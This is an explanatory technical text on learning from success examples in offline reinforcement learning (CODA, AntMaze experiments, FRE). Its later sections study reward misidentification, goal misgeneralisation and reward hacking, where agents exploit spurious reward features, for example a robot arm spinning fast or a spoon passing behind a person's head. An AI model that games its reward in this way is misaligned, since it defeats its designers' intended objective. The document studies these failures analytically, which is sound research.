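Context-goal pairs contain successes but no failures, so a reward model trained on them alone can return 1 for every state. Fan and colleagues avoid this problem with a method called Contextual goal-Oriented Data Augmentation (CODA), which doesn't predict rewards at all. It changes the task slightly, so that every recorded transition has a known reward of 0. Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Data Sharing for Multi-Tasked Goal-Oriented Problems*, presented an earlier version at a workshop. (An unrelated method for teams of agents, described in *CODA* (2026), has the same name.)

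### An extra action that ends the task

In the original corridor task, the reward belongs to a state. Under the dock context, being in cell 6 earns 1. The designer can't label the log with certainty, because any recorded state might lie in the goal set. CODA moves the reward to a new action, $a^+$, which means "finish here". Taking $a^+$ in any state ends the episode by sending the agent to an artificial terminal state $s^+$. The new reward is

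$$\bar R(s,c,a) = \mathbb{1}(s \in G_c)\,\mathbb{1}(a = a^+),$$

so the agent earns 1 for finishing inside the goal set and 0 for anything else. The ordinary actions work as before.

The recorded robot never took $a^+$, so all its transitions have a reward of 0, including any that pass through the goal set. A context-goal pair gives the reward of 1, because it identifies a state where finishing is correct. The method has four steps:

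1. For each context-goal pair $(c,s)$, create a transition from $s$ to $s^+$ under context $c$, with action $a^+$ and reward 1.
2. Remove any rewards and end-of-episode markers from the log.
3. Pair each recorded transition $(s,a,s')$ with contexts from the context-goal pairs. Keep the action $a$ and set the reward to 0.
4. Train an ordinary offline learner that uses Bellman backups, such as IQL, on both sets of transitions.

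The corridor log has seven transitions. CODA combines each one with the pairs ("deliver to the dock", 6) and ("return to the charger", 1) to make 14 transitions with reward 0, and adds two with reward 1. A million transitions and 10,000 pairs would give 10 billion combinations, which is too many to store, so in practice the program creates them as it draws each training batch.

The second loop of the printed algorithm appears to contain a misprint. It gives the recorded transitions the action $a^+$, while the text and the appendix keep the original action. The text must be right, because with $a^+$ in the second loop, the data would contain no real moves for the agent to learn from, and recorded visits to the dock would count as evidence that finishing there earns no reward.

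### How the value reaches the first cell

Suppose the context is "deliver to the dock" and the learner is an exact table of values. In cell 6, taking $a^+$ earns 1 and ends the episode, so the cell is worth 1. The recorded move from cell 5 to cell 6 has a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 1, so it is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Each further step back multiplies the value by 0.9:

$$\begin{aligned}
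V(6) &= 1, & V(5) &= 0.9, & V(4) &= 0.81,\\
V(3) &= 0.729, & V(2) &= 0.656, & V(1) &= 0.590.
\end{aligned}$$

These are the same values that the true reward gives, and stitching works as usual.

When the goal is "return to the charger", cell 1 has a value of 1, but cells 2 to 6 stay at 0 because a goal example can't supply the moves missing from the data.

CODA resembles zero labelling (UDS), but its zero rewards are correct by definition, while those in UDS can be wrong. Under UDS, unlabelled arrivals at the dock lower its estimated reward. Under CODA, one goal example is enough to give the dock a value of 1, because the unlabelled arrivals are not evidence about $a^+$.

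IQL only approximates the maximum, which matters for goals that the recorded robot visits and then leaves. In cell 1 under the charger context, the data contain $a^+$, worth 1, and the move right, worth 0. If $a^+$ makes up a share $p$ of the samples in that cell, IQL's lopsided loss gives

$$V(1) = \frac{\tau p}{\tau p + (1-\tau)(1-p)}.$$

At $\tau = 0.9$, the value is 0.9 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.5 for $p = 0.1$, so the share of goal examples in the training data can affect the result. Fan and colleagues draw half of each batch from the goal examples.

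They use $a^+$ only to train the value function. The policy chooses among the real actions, so the trained agent cannot signal that it has reached the goal. In their experiments the simulator checks for success and ends the episode, but a real robot would need another way to detect when to stop.

### Why the best policies stay the same

The designer cares about the original task, so a good policy for the modified task needs to be good for the original one too. Fan and colleagues prove this by converting policies for each task into policies for the other.

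Any policy for the original task can be extended with the rule that it chooses $a^+$ when it enters the goal set. The policy then has the same return in both tasks, $\gamma^T$ if it reaches the goal set in $T$ steps and 0 if it never does.

We can convert any policy for the modified task into one for the original task by replacing $a^+$ with a random real action wherever the policy would choose it. Outside the goal set, this can't lower the return, because $a^+$ gives 0 reward there and ends the episode. Inside the goal set, the replacement doesn't affect the return, because the original task has already given its reward on arrival. The conversion therefore never lowers the return, and converting an optimal policy for the modified task gives an optimal policy for the original one.

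The discount makes the agent finish at the first goal it reaches. Finishing at one dock earns a reward of 1, while travelling on to finish at another earns at most 0.9. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the agent might go on to a second dock, which would still be a success.

### Learning without negative examples

The recorded transitions prevent the value function from collapsing to 1 for every state, as a reward model trained only on successes does. Such a function would fit the goal examples but not the transitions. The only recorded move from cell 3 leads to cell 4 and earns no reward, so cell 3 should be worth 0.9 times as much as cell 4, and they can't both be worth 1.

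The moves don't rule out that cell 3 is a dock, though. The data contain no example of $a^+$ in cell 3, so a neural network might estimate that finishing there is worth 1. A pessimistic learner such as IQL or conservative Q-learning ignores or lowers this estimate. A learner without pessimism could learn to finish wherever it is.

With IQL, the data do not determine cell 6's value under the charger context, because no recorded move starts there. If the network has learned from the dock context that cell 6 is worth 1, it might return a similar value under the charger context. Backups would then spread this value to the cells on the left, and a robot told to return to the charger would head for the dock. In a large log, other runs usually continue from nearby states and correct such errors, but there may be none at the end of a corridor or in a rarely visited room.

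### What the theorem assumes

Fan and colleagues prove that CODA can learn from successes alone when it uses an algorithm called PSPI. For each candidate policy, PSPI finds the lowest estimate of its return that the data allow, and it then chooses the policy whose lowest estimate is highest. The version for CODA learns two functions. One, $f(s,c,a)$, estimates the value of a real action, and the other, $g(s,c)$, estimates the value of finishing. They have to satisfy, as nearly as the data require,

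$$f(s,c,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max\{g(s',c),\, f(s',c,\pi)\}\big] \quad\text{on recorded transitions},$$

$$g(s,c) = 1 \quad\text{on goal examples},$$

where $f(s',c,\pi)$ is the average value of the action that the policy $\pi$ would take next. If PSPI considers a $g$ that is too high outside the goal set, the true reward also fits the data and gives a lower estimate. The estimate for a policy is therefore, with high probability, no higher than the policy's true return.

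Let $N$ be the number of recorded transitions, $M$ the number of context-goal pairs and $J$ the expected return. With high probability, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim C_{\text{dyn}}(\pi)\left(\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{L}{M}}\right) + C_{\text{goal}}(\pi)\sqrt{\frac{L}{M}}$$

for every candidate policy $\pi$. The factor $L$ grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions and policies. Combining a million transitions with 10,000 pairs doesn't provide 10 billion independent samples. Apart from $L$ and the coverage factors, the two square roots are 0.001 and 0.01, so in this case more goal examples would help more than more driving.

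The two coverage factors compare the size of the errors on the policy's route with their size on the data. $C_{\text{dyn}}$ does this for the moves towards the goal, and $C_{\text{goal}}$ for the goal states the policy reaches. A route can have good coverage even if it includes states missing from the data, provided that functions that are accurate on the data are also accurate at those states. Suppose a goal example puts the robot 6.02 metres along a corridor, and the nearest recorded position is 5.97 metres. A smooth function would give the two positions almost the same value, whereas a table would treat them as unrelated states and pass no value from the goal example back to the recorded data.

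Coverage needs to be good for only one successful policy. If a truck has several suitable warehouses, the data need to cover a route to one of them, and the goal examples need to cover that warehouse. Examples of warehouses that the truck cannot reach are harmless in theory, because no recorded route links them to the truck and their value therefore does not propagate back to it.

MAHALO, an earlier method for unlabelled data, has a guarantee that depends on negative examples. Its coverage factor divides a candidate reward's errors at the non-goal states on the route by its errors on the labelled data. A reward of 1 everywhere is wrong at all of those non-goal states but has no error on the goal examples, so without negative examples the factor is infinite. In CODA's bound, an error in $g$ matters only at the goal state where the route ends, and a value of 1 is correct there.

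The theorem also requires the set of candidate functions $f$ to contain the true Q-function of every candidate policy, and the set of candidates for $g$ to contain the true reward. Backing up any candidate $f$ must produce another candidate, and so must taking the larger of $g$ and $f$. This closure requirement is standard in offline theory but hard to check for a neural network. The proof assumes that episodes start outside the goal set and that all goal examples are correct. The proof covers PSPI but not IQL, the learner used in all the experiments. Fan and colleagues expect similar conditions to apply to other pessimistic learners but do not prove it.

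### Three versions of AntMaze

Fan and colleagues tested CODA on D4RL's AntMaze recordings, after removing the rewards and end-of-episode markers. They created context-goal pairs in three ways:

- In the original maze, the context is a position near the benchmark's usual goal, and success means getting within 0.5 units of it. The goal examples are recorded states in which the benchmark had marked the episode as finished. Fan and colleagues added a little noise to every part of these states except the position. The contexts are so close together that this is almost a single task.
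- In four rooms, the context is a room number and any state in the room is a success. The goal examples are up to 20,000 noisy copies of recorded states. The score averages the success rates for three rooms.
- In random cells, the context can be any position outside the walls, and success means getting within 2 units of it. Each goal set again has up to 20,000 examples from the log. This version requires the agent to generalise to contexts that it has not seen.

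All methods used IQL with the same settings. PDS, the cautious reward predictor of Hu and colleagues, trained ten networks on the goal examples, and plain prediction trained one. "UDS with prediction" trained a classifier to separate the goal examples from random combinations of recorded states and contexts. These three methods marked a recorded state as a success if its predicted reward exceeded a cutoff, which Fan and colleagues derived from the predictions for the goal examples.

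Goal prediction learns two separate models. The first, a diffusion model, generates a target state from the context by gradually removing noise. The second is a policy for reaching that state, trained by hindsight relabelling. The last method in the comparison had access to the oracle reward for any combination of state and context.

The table shows average success rates in per cent. A dash means that Fan and colleagues didn't run the method.

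| Version | CODA | PDS | Goal prediction | Plain prediction | UDS with prediction | Oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original maze (six datasets) | 70.8 | 50.5 | 31.2 | 20.7 | 21.2 | 66.6 |
| Four rooms (four datasets) | 75.0 | 30.6 | 52.4 | – | – | 75.5 |
| Random cells (four datasets) | 66.8 | 55.5 | 55.8 | – | – | 64.7 |
| Random cells, distant contexts | 64.7 | 49.9 | 58.3 | – | – | 63.3 |

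CODA has the highest average in every row among the methods that don't use the oracle reward. The evidence is strongest in four rooms, where it beats PDS and goal prediction on all four datasets by margins far larger than the variation between training runs. On one dataset for the large maze, for example, it scores 65.5 with a standard error of 2.5, compared with 13.9 for PDS and 41.4 for goal prediction.

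The random-cells results are much less certain. Here are the scores for each dataset, with standard errors over five training runs. The "play" and "diverse" datasets record a robot heading for different places in the same maze.

| Dataset | CODA | Goal prediction | PDS | Oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, play | 76.8 ± 6.1 | 66.7 ± 7.2 | 52.0 ± 8.8 | 71.9 ± 0.1 |
| Medium maze, diverse | 78.2 ± 6.5 | 69.7 ± 8.7 | 60.9 ± 11.3 | 79.3 ± 6.1 |
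| Large maze, play | 57.6 ± 12.4 | 42.4 ± 8.2 | 50.6 ± 6.4 | 49.4 ± 9.3 |
| Large maze, diverse | 54.7 ± 8.8 | 44.2 ± 8.1 | 58.3 ± 9.2 | 58.2 ± 3.4 |

PDS beats CODA on the last dataset. On the third, CODA's lead of 7 points is half the standard error of the difference. Averaged over the four datasets, CODA leads both PDS and goal prediction by about 11 points, or a little under two standard errors if the training runs are independent. CODA's advantage is likely real, but five runs per dataset are too few to be sure.

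In the last version, the test contexts all lie in a small area far from where the robot starts. CODA's average falls only from 66.8 to 64.7. Goal prediction does better than CODA on one of the four datasets, 70.5 to 67.9, and its average rises slightly. Fan and colleagues present this as a test of generalisation to a different distribution of contexts, but the training contexts came from all over the maze, so they probably included many in or near that area. The test therefore doesn't show how CODA would handle a kind of context absent from its training data.

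In the original maze experiments, plain prediction matches CODA's score of 72.8 on one of the two datasets for the smallest maze. Fan and colleagues left this maze out of the later experiments because even poor reward labels give fairly good results there. In the larger mazes, plain prediction succeeds at most 0.5% of the time. CODA's lowest score is 36.8, on one dataset for the large maze. The oracle reward gives only 34.2 on that dataset, so the data or the learner seems to limit the result more than the labels do.

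PDS depends heavily on its settings. Fan and colleagues chose its cutoff and penalty size on one medium-maze dataset, where it scores 66.8. With the same settings, it scores 22.8 on the other dataset for that maze. CODA has no cutoff to set, which is an advantage for a designer who can't test policies.

### When a predicted goal is out of reach

Goal prediction can fail even if both of its models work perfectly. Suppose the context is "go to either end of the corridor", so the goal set is {1, 6}, and both cells appear equally often among the goal examples. The diffusion model then generates cell 1 half the time. But the log contains no leftward move from cell 3, so a robot that starts there has no known route to cell 1 and fails in half of its attempts. CODA gives cells 1 and 6 a value of 1 each, but only the value of cell 6 reaches cell 3, so the robot goes right every time.

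The goal predictor also can't determine which goal is nearest, because its input includes the context but not the robot's position. With more data, the corridor robot could reach both ends, but it would still sometimes walk from cell 5 to cell 1.

Goal prediction also does poorly in the original maze, where it averages 31.2. All the goals there are close together, so unreachable goals don't explain this result. Fan and colleagues attribute it to a shortage of varied examples for training the diffusion model.

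### How CODA can beat the true reward

CODA averages 70.8 in the original maze, compared with 66.6 for the oracle reward, even though CODA's labels can't be more accurate than the oracle's true ones. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each method trains on a success. The oracle method labels random combinations of recorded states and contexts, most of which are failures. If 1% of the combinations are successes, a batch of 1,024 contains about ten, whereas a CODA batch of the same size contains 512 because half of it consists of goal examples.

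The averages fit this explanation. In four rooms, a random context matches a recorded state about a quarter of the time if the rooms are equally common in the log, so the oracle learner has many successes to learn from. Its average is almost the same as CODA's. CODA leads by 2.1 points in random cells, where the goal sets are smaller, and by 4.2 in the original maze, which has the smallest goal areas. But both differences are within two standard errors, so the trend may be due to chance.

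CODA's largest single gain over the oracle reward also looks partly accidental. On one dataset for the large maze, CODA scores 60.0 when goal examples make up 50% of each batch, while the oracle reward scores 41.2. When Fan and colleagues changed that share to 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%, CODA's score dropped to 50.8, 45.2, 43.6 and 46.6 respectively.

Averaged over all six datasets, success was 69.5% when goal examples made up 10% of the batch, 68.9% at 30%, and 70.8% at 50%. It fell to 64.9% at 70% and 62.1% at 90%. A 10% share may work well because goal examples are concentrated in the goal areas, so they can be common there even if they are rare in the batch. With a 90% share, the learner trains on few real moves and has less chance to learn how to reach the goal.

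The comparison doesn't include an oracle learner whose batches contain the same share of successes as CODA's. Such a learner might close the gap. "Oracle reward" is therefore a useful reference for label quality, but it isn't an upper limit on performance.

### Why zero labels fail here

UDS did well on a medium AntMaze in Yu and colleagues' experiments, but the version in Fan and colleagues' comparison scored below 1 on both medium-maze datasets. The two versions used very different data.

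Yu and colleagues used labelled expert transitions that contained the reward for reaching the goal, so UDS only had to avoid corrupting this signal with incorrect zero rewards. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) also notes that UDS relies on such a labelled dataset, and describes the method as effective in "highly specific offline RL scenarios".

Context-goal pairs consist of states without actions or next states, so they provide no labelled transitions. Plain UDS would give the whole log a reward of 0, leaving the agent no reward signal to learn from. Fan and colleagues therefore combined UDS with a classifier trained with the recorded states as failures. The result is closer to ORIL, which separates demonstrations from unlabelled runs, and it has the same problem with false negatives, where successful states in the log are labelled as failures.

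Fan and colleagues added noise to the goal examples but not to the log, which may have made this worse. The classifier could partly recognise successes by their noise, so a noiseless recorded state at the goal would look like a failure. This can't be the whole explanation, because plain prediction uses no negative examples and also fails in the same mazes.

### How far the results extend

The experiments use a simulated robot whose state is a short list of numbers, and the contexts are room numbers or positions. The motivating example is a spoken instruction to a truck driver, but Fan and colleagues didn't test instructions or camera images. They suggest using features from large pretrained models for these cases. In theory CODA would need no changes, but the value function would have to recognise that two different photographs show the same warehouse.

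The goal examples are also closer to the recorded states than they might be in practice. Fan and colleagues made them by adding a small amount of noise to recorded states, so that no example matched a recorded state exactly, but almost every example is still very near one. A designer who combines car trajectories with a separate list of landmarks wouldn't have this advantage. The cameras, lighting or vehicles could differ, and the network might not connect the two datasets. The experiments also use up to 20,000 examples per goal set, so they don't show what happens with only a few.

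The experiments use only correct examples, and CODA cannot detect wrong ones. Suppose someone adds ("deliver to the dock", 4) to the corridor data. Cell 4 is then worth 1, so a robot in cell 1 heads for it, which is also the right direction for the dock. In cell 4, moving left and moving right both have a value of 0.81, because cells 3 and 5 are both worth 0.9. In cell 5, moving on to the dock and moving back to cell 4 are also equally good. The robot has no "finish" action, so it wanders around cell 4 until it happens to reach the dock.

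CODA also leaves distant rewards sparse. Self-supervised shaping, such as the graph reward of Mezghani and colleagues, addresses this problem but needs a target state. The two approaches are therefore partly complementary. There appears to be no published experiment comparing them directly, and no direct successor to CODA.

### Related methods that use other labels

The RCE method of *Replacing Rewards with Examples* started backups from success examples before CODA did. RCE uses one collection of examples for one task, while CODA trains a single policy for many contexts. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022) introduced SMODICE, which can also learn offline from success examples. It trains the policy so that the distribution of states it visits is similar to that of the examples. Fan and colleagues did not include either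 method in their comparison.

Some recent work on robots instead uses labels for both successes and failures. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a model that controls robots from images and instructions. A label at the end of each episode determines the reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful episode,} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed episode,} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

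The value of a state in a successful episode is then the negative of the number of steps left, and a large $C_{\text{fail}}$ gives failed episodes low values. *OGPO* (2026) divides robot runs into segments that each end at a key state, and labels each segment as complete or incomplete. Its reward function applies a small penalty per step, rewards progress through a completed segment, and adds a bonus if the segment succeeds or a penalty if it fails.

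These methods can learn from recorded failures, but someone has to label the outcome of every run or segment. CODA needs only examples of goals, which can come from a different source. It could also use known failures. For example, a designer who knows that cell 4 is not a dock could add a transition from cell 4 with action $a^+$ and reward 0. Fan and colleagues didn't test this.

### Describing a task with a few rewards

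A designer may also be able to score a handful of states. Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, train an agent that can use such scores immediately. Their method, functional reward encoding (FRE), works in three stages:

1. Invent random reward functions and score recorded states with each one. An encoder network turns a set of scored states into a short code $z$, and a decoder uses $z$ to predict the scores of other states. A penalty on the information in $z$ keeps the code simple.
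2. Freeze the encoder and train a policy $\pi(a \mid s,z)$ with IQL on many of these invented rewards.
3. When the designer has a real task, encode 32 states with their true rewards and give the resulting $z$ to the policy. The agent needs no further training.

In the corridor, the designer could give the dock a score of 1 and cells 1, 2, 4 and 5 a score of 0. If the encoder was trained on enough invented tasks, it should produce a code for "go to cell 6", which replaces the context.

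The invented rewards determine which tasks the agent can handle. Frans and colleagues use an equal mixture of random goals, random linear functions of the state, and small neural networks with random weights. They call this mixture somewhat ad hoc and don't know whether a best one exists.

"Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings" compares functional reward encoding (FRE) with two earlier methods that also accept a new reward without retraining, forward-backward representations and successor features. Both rely on linear functions of learned features, and both received 5,120 scored states, while FRE received 32. Goal-conditioned IQL (GCIQL) takes a target state and can't use other rewards. Scores run from 0 to 100.

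| Task | FRE | Forward-backward | Successor features | GCIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AntMaze, reaching goals | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 40.0 |
| Large AntMaze, moving in a given direction | 55.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Walker, reaching goals | 94 | 58 | 100 | 92 |
| Walker, moving at a given velocity | 34 | 64 | 38 | – |
| Cheetah, reaching goals | 58 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Cheetah, moving at a given velocity | 20 | 51 | 25 | – |
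| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 66 | 3 | 1 | 59 |

FRE handles the widest range of tasks, but forward-backward representations score about twice as high on the velocity tasks, and GCIQL is far better at reaching goals with the cheetah, a simulated running robot. These results don't support the strong claim by Frans and colleagues that FRE is the first method to solve all types of tasks consistently. FRE's AntMaze score can't be compared directly with CODA's, because the two studies test different goals.

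The two methods also need different information. FRE can represent tasks that have no goal set, such as running in a certain direction, but its scored states must show what distinguishes success from failure. If all 32 have a reward of 1, they are equally consistent with the intended task and with one in which every state is a success. If the designer picks the states at random from a log in which 1% of states lie in the goal set, there is a 72% chance that all 32 have a reward of 0, which gives no indication of where the goal is. CODA needs neither scored failures nor examples at test time, provided that its training contexts were similar enough to the new one.

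## How a learned reward departs from the designer's objective

A robot can do the wrong thing even when every label, demonstration or goal example is correct. Sometimes the learned reward is wrong, so the robot earns a high return for behaviour the designer didn't want. Sometimes the reward is right, but the policy generalises badly and goes to the wrong place in situations training didn't cover.

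Suppose the corridor robot learns to deliver to the dock at the right-hand end, and then moves to a second building where the dock is at the left-hand end. It turns right and stops at a blank wall. If the learned reward gives the wall a 1, the reward is at fault. If the reward gives the dock a 1 and the wall a 0, the policy is at fault, and correcting the labels won't help. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Behaviour that exploits a wrong reward scores highly on that reward, while a policy with the wrong goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained with. They call the second problem goal misgeneralisation if the agent still acts competently; an agent that merely gets stuck has a capability problem.

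### A small error in an important place

Suppose a reward predictor is correct in every corridor cell except cell 3, where it returns 0.9 instead of 0, and an episode ends at the first predicted goal. A robot that starts in cell 1 stops in cell 3 after two steps, with a predicted return of 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729, and never makes its delivery. It would stop there even if the episode didn't end, because the return from cell 1 for reaching the dock is only 0.590.

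An accuracy check could easily miss this error. If one in a thousand recorded states is cell 3, the mean squared error is only 0.001 × 0.9² = 0.00081, but the regret, the return lost compared with the best policy, is still the full 0.590.

A short calculation shows where the loss comes from. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward $R$, let $\hat\pi$ be the best under the predicted reward $\hat R$, and let $J$ be the expected return. Since $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ under $\hat R$,

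$$J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\hat\pi) \le \big[J_R(\pi^*) - J_{\hat R}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J_{\hat R}(\hat\pi) - J_R(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first bracket is how much the predictor undervalues the best policy, and the second is how much it overvalues the learned policy. In this example, if the robot earns a reward only where it chooses to finish, the first is 0 and the second is 0.729.

The error on the log limits these brackets only through the coverage ratio $C_\pi$, which compares how often a policy visits a state with how often the data do. For any policy,

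$$|J_{\hat R}(\pi) - J_R(\pi)| \le \frac{\sqrt{C_\pi \cdot \text{MSE}}}{1-\gamma},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error on the log. Cell 3 accounts for 8.1% of the discounted time of a robot that stops there, but only 0.1% of the log, so $C_\pi$ is at least 81. The bound is then at least 2.6, which is useless when no return can exceed 1. To bring it down to 0.1, the mean squared error would have to be about 0.0000012. The designer also can't calculate the ratio for $\hat\pi$ in advance, because the predictor's errors help to determine where $\hat\pi$ goes.

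A distance between rewards is more informative than the average error if it ignores differences that don't affect how policies are ranked, as the one Skalse and Abate propose does. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and Gleave, 2023) defines a family of such distances that give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a distance near 0 means that two rewards rank policies almost identically, and a distance near 1 means that the rankings are almost opposite. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a distance of 0.5 doesn't indicate that the learned reward is partly correct. Computing the distance requires the true reward, which is normally available only in benchmarks.

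The designer can instead collect labels in states the learned policy will visit. In the corridor, a single label saying that cell 3 is not a dock would remove the error. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this idea without letting the agent act. It learns a model of the dynamics from the log, simulates runs in the model, and asks for preferences between those runs. This removes the coverage ratio for the reward from the bound. The dynamics model still has errors, so a simulated run may not match what the robot would do.

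### When an accidental feature predicts success

A reward model can also be accurate on all the recorded data because it uses a feature that happens to accompany success. If every delivery in the log finishes at the right-hand end of the corridor, a reward that rises with the cell number fits the data well. If someone later extends the corridor beyond cell 6, a robot that maximises this reward would drive past the dock.

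In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in three simulated tasks, where a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons between recorded runs, with labels derived from the true reward. They then trained one agent online on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

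| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On the reaching task, the failing agent had a higher return under the learned reward (45.0) than the successful agent (3.4), and the other two tasks show the same pattern. Poor policy training therefore doesn't explain the failures. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, where a learned reward has a low test error but produces a bad policy.

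In the reaching task, the agent folded up the arm and spun it. High speed had a slight correlation with high reward in the recorded runs, so the agent earned a large reward by spinning much faster than the recorded arm. In the feeding task, most recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned that a smaller signed distance was better. Its reward therefore kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the person's head. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the general problem that a learned reward with many inputs may be open to exploitation if it is far too high along even one of them.

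On the reaching task, performance improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs removed. Removing them didn't help on the feeding task, because the true reward also depends on the distance between spoon and mouth. The designer therefore can't solve the problem just by listing the relevant features. Validation accuracy also didn't reliably predict policy quality. With noisy preference labels, some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

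### Broader examples, reasons and failures

The most direct remedy is to collect examples in which the accidental feature does not coincide with the goal. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, using a robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for picking up a cube, the larger cube was always red and the smaller one blue, and the colours were swapped for the test.

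Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a reason to each comparison, in this case "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$. If $\phi$ is the vector that represents a run, the part of it that relates to the reason is

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi.$$

Training makes this part account for the preference. In the stricter of two versions, training also pushes the remainder, $\phi - \phi_{\parallel}$, to contribute the same reward to both runs. The table shows each reward model's accuracy, as a percentage of comparisons, on camera images after the colours changed, with the stricter version in the last column.

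| Action | Trained on one task | Trained on four tasks | Four tasks with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 16.7 | 53.3 | 96.0 |
| Push | 61.0 | 86.7 | 100.0 |
| Place | 46.0 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Pull | 5.3 | 58.7 | 98.0 |

A score far below 50 means the model follows the colour. Training on four tasks helps because the larger cube is red in two of them and blue in the other two, so colour alone no longer explains all the preferences. Adding reasons improves the score further, even though the instruction already mentions the larger cube. Reasons help less when the models receive numerical states instead of images. They raise accuracy on picking up only from 70.7% to 77.3%, and lower it on pulling from 90.7% to 86.0%.

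Hwang and colleagues also labelled recorded runs with the rewards and trained offline policies on them. Policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards generally succeeded more often than those trained with rewards learned without reasons. The designer may not need to explain every choice. When trained on two tasks with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, ReCouPLe judged 78.3% of the picking comparisons correctly from numerical states, compared with 54.0% for a single-task model without reasons. But a program supplied all these reasons, and people might give vague or mistaken ones.

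Extra examples can sometimes help even without labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model had to find the odd one out among five foods. A reward model trained only on sets of four fruits and one other item could learn the rule "not a fruit", which fails on sets of vegetables. A model that also trained on unlabelled vegetable sets learned the correct rule. This approach relies on the same rule applying to both categories.

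Negative examples remove some wrong rules but may leave others. If the designer marks cell 4 as a failure, the robot can rule out "every cell is a dock" but not "every cell to the right of cell 4 is a dock". Failures can also have features that did not cause them. In an experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, using a motion that depended on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion appeared more often with one background colour. One method's classifiers, trained to separate failed states from successful ones, appeared to associate failure with the stacked book rather than with the background colour that caused the failures. Another method, which looked for the demonstrations responsible for failure, reached a success rate of 84%.

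### Correct rewards and a wrong goal

Accidental features of the training environment can mislead a policy even when its reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained agents online in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

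In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the value function and the policy had learned different wrong goals. The value function assigned high values to states near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the wall was made passable, the policy took the agent straight through it in all 114 tests, away from the states with the highest values. Offline learners such as IQL also train separate networks for values and actions, so a designer who inspects only the values could miss an error in the policy.

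Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked how rare the situations that expose a wrong goal can be before training fails to rule it out. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations in which pursuing the wrong goal can lower the agent's return. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that fails in all these situations and is optimal elsewhere loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return may therefore accept this policy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. For example, if 1% of the situations expose the wrong goal, a training return within 0.02 of the best does not guarantee that the policy pursues the intended goal.

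One test of this used a simulated mouse that had to find cheese in a maze, usually in one corner. With ordinary training, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was, until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a similar task, where the cheese was usually on a dish, it was enough for 1% of the training mazes to have the cheese off the dish. The 2% figure from CoinRun therefore does not hold generally.

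One remedy is to train more often on situations where the agent has high regret. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so those mazes become more common in training. With exact regret values, the most flexible method worked in all three test environments even when only 0.001% of the initial mazes were revealing. With estimated regret, the same method did worse than ordinary training in an environment with keys and chests.

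An offline learner could use estimated regret to give rare recorded situations more weight, but it can't create situations that the log lacks. The method also assumes that the reward is reliable in the revealing cases, which may have the fewest labels when the reward is learned. Predicting an agent's goal from its training process remains a research problem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies it using more than 100 ways of training an agent.

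### Conditions missing from the goal set

Suppose a smooth route to the dock takes five steps, and a rough one takes three but breaks the cargo. If the goal set contains every state in which the robot is at the dock, the rough route is worth 0.729 and the smooth one 0.590, so the robot takes the rough route and delivers broken cargo. The reward matches the goal set exactly, but the goal set omits the designer's requirement that the cargo arrive intact.

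This is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through behaviour the designer didn't intend. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when it is possible. Two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

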